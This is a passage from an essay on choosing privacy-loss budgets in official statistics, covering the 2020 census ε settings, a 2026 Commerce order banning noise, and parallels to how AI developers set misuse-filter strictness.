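| A strict limit of the kind privacy advocates recommend | 0.1 | $63,000 | $18 |
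| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| Privacy weighted by the ratio of schoolchildren to other people | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |

The "equal weight" result depends on the currency unit, because the calculation measures privacy harm in dollars but funding errors in squared dollars. Using cents instead of dollars raises ε from 2.52 to 11.7. The $1,400 price of privacy is also doubtful. It is roughly the average loss among people who had lost money to identity theft, but the model requires an expected loss, which accounts for the chance of becoming a victim. If that chance were 5%, the best ε would be almost 7. Abowd and Schmutte call the example illustrative and say there is almost no evidence on what accurate public statistics are worth.

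Abowd and Schmutte also explain why individuals can't make this choice for themselves. Everybody gets the same statistics and the same ε, so both are public goods and society has to choose one level. Their rule adds up everyone's preferences, so only the averages matter, and it could neglect a minority with much more to lose. They recount that during the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the army small-area data for the internment of Japanese Americans, and gave the Secret Service individual records of those living in Washington.

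A stricter filter on a language model also protects people who have never paid for the model. Customers who dislike refusals can move to another company, but potential victims have no comparable way to ask for more protection. A developer that responds only to its customers will therefore tend to choose too little protection. For minor harms such as spam, putting a price on the harm may work well enough. For catastrophic misuse, a limit on the probability of the event is easier to defend, although attack tests can't prove that a developer has met it.

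### How the Census Bureau chose

The 2020 census shows how an agency made such a choice in practice. The bureau applied trial versions of its noise method to 2010 data and published the results so that users could compare them with the earlier statistics. According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), more than 600 experimental runs informed the settings for the April 2021 version. The total ε rose at each stage:

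| Version | ε for data on people | ε for data on housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four demonstration releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 demonstration | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final choice for redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The bureau had always expected the final value to be much higher than those in the early releases. It also judged the settings against accuracy targets based on the Justice Department's needs for redistricting and voting-rights cases, according to a Census Bureau (2021) announcement. A committee consisting only of senior career officials made the final decision.

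In its June 2021 announcement, the Census Bureau lists five kinds of feedback that influenced the final settings. All five concern accuracy, and they include requests for better data on tribal areas, race and ethnicity, and vacant housing. The bureau refused some users' request for nearly perfect counts for every block, because such counts would have made the protection unworkable. But it had consulted people who use the data, and they had little reason to ask for more privacy. An ε of 19.61 guarantees only that one person's data can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most about 330 million. That is a very weak guarantee, although the actual loss of privacy may be far smaller.

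In June 2026 the Department of Commerce overruled the bureau's approach. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans adding noise to any statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead reduce the detail of their figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) points out in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* that the order took effect immediately and without public comment.

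The case for the ban depends on what users want from a statistic. Suppose seven people in a village are over 80. With noise, the bureau might publish nine, which is wrong. Without noise, it might publish "fewer than ten", which is true but vague, or give a count only for the whole county. Someone relying on a single figure may prefer the vague answer, while a researcher who adds up hundreds of villages may prefer the noise, which largely cancels out. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had reduced trust in the statistics, but acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the data available for small areas and groups. At a conference in August, officials confirmed that the bureau would stop publishing some datasets altogether, according to notes attendees shared with Talking Points Memo (2026).

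In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that the trade-off remains when methods are taken away. A joint statement published by the Population Association of America (PAA, 2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. An elected government has a good claim to decide how much privacy the public should give up for accurate statistics. But the order settles the technical question of which methods to use without setting an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the agencies to find a balance with fewer methods.

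### Guides to thought or to action?

Cox, Karr and Kinney argue in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that charts of risk against utility guide thought but not action. They make their case with transparency, tables and survey weights, and more briefly with surveys that follow people over time and administrative records.

Other work shows why these subjects are hard to reduce to a point on a chart. In 2010 the Census Bureau used a secret method to swap records and protect its data, and *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* reports that users were generally unaware of the changes. Two equally accurate releases aren't equally useful if only one comes with a description of the errors to expect. The risk from publishing a table depends on what other data is available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds some figures on local employment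 and wages, but Abowd and Schmutte describe an attack that recovers them quite precisely from related figures and earlier tables. Survey weights, which give the number of people each record represents, are needed to calculate correct totals, but they can also reveal how the statistical office selected a respondent.

The best reply is that an office can't avoid choosing a balance between risk and usefulness. If it publishes anything, it accepts some risk and some loss of usefulness, and without a chart nobody can see how much. *An In-Depth Examination* describes how the bureau used many measures of accuracy, developed with users, instead of a single score for the census's benefit. The bureau also published its code, which addresses the transparency problem. In addition, ε can be added up across tables and years.

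A chart of risk and usefulness can settle a decision when one option is better on both. Abowd and Schmutte describe how the Census Bureau protects its business data before the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the published figures to calculate the national accounts. If the two agencies shared the confidential data and protected only the final accounts, the results would be both more accurate and more private, so people could prefer that arrangement without deciding how much privacy is worth. But when neither option is better on both, Cox, Karr and Kinney are right that the chart doesn't provide the value judgement needed to choose.

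AI developers could, like the bureau, show outsiders the results at several settings before choosing one. Independent testers could measure how well the model resists attacks and does harmless work at each setting, without publishing the attacks that succeed. The bureau's experience also suggests consulting people who can speak for potential victims, such as public health officials or fraud investigators, since the model's users will mostly report how the protection hinders them. For the gravest harms, a public authority has a better claim than the developer to set the limit, because the developer earns money from the model while other people bear most of the risk.
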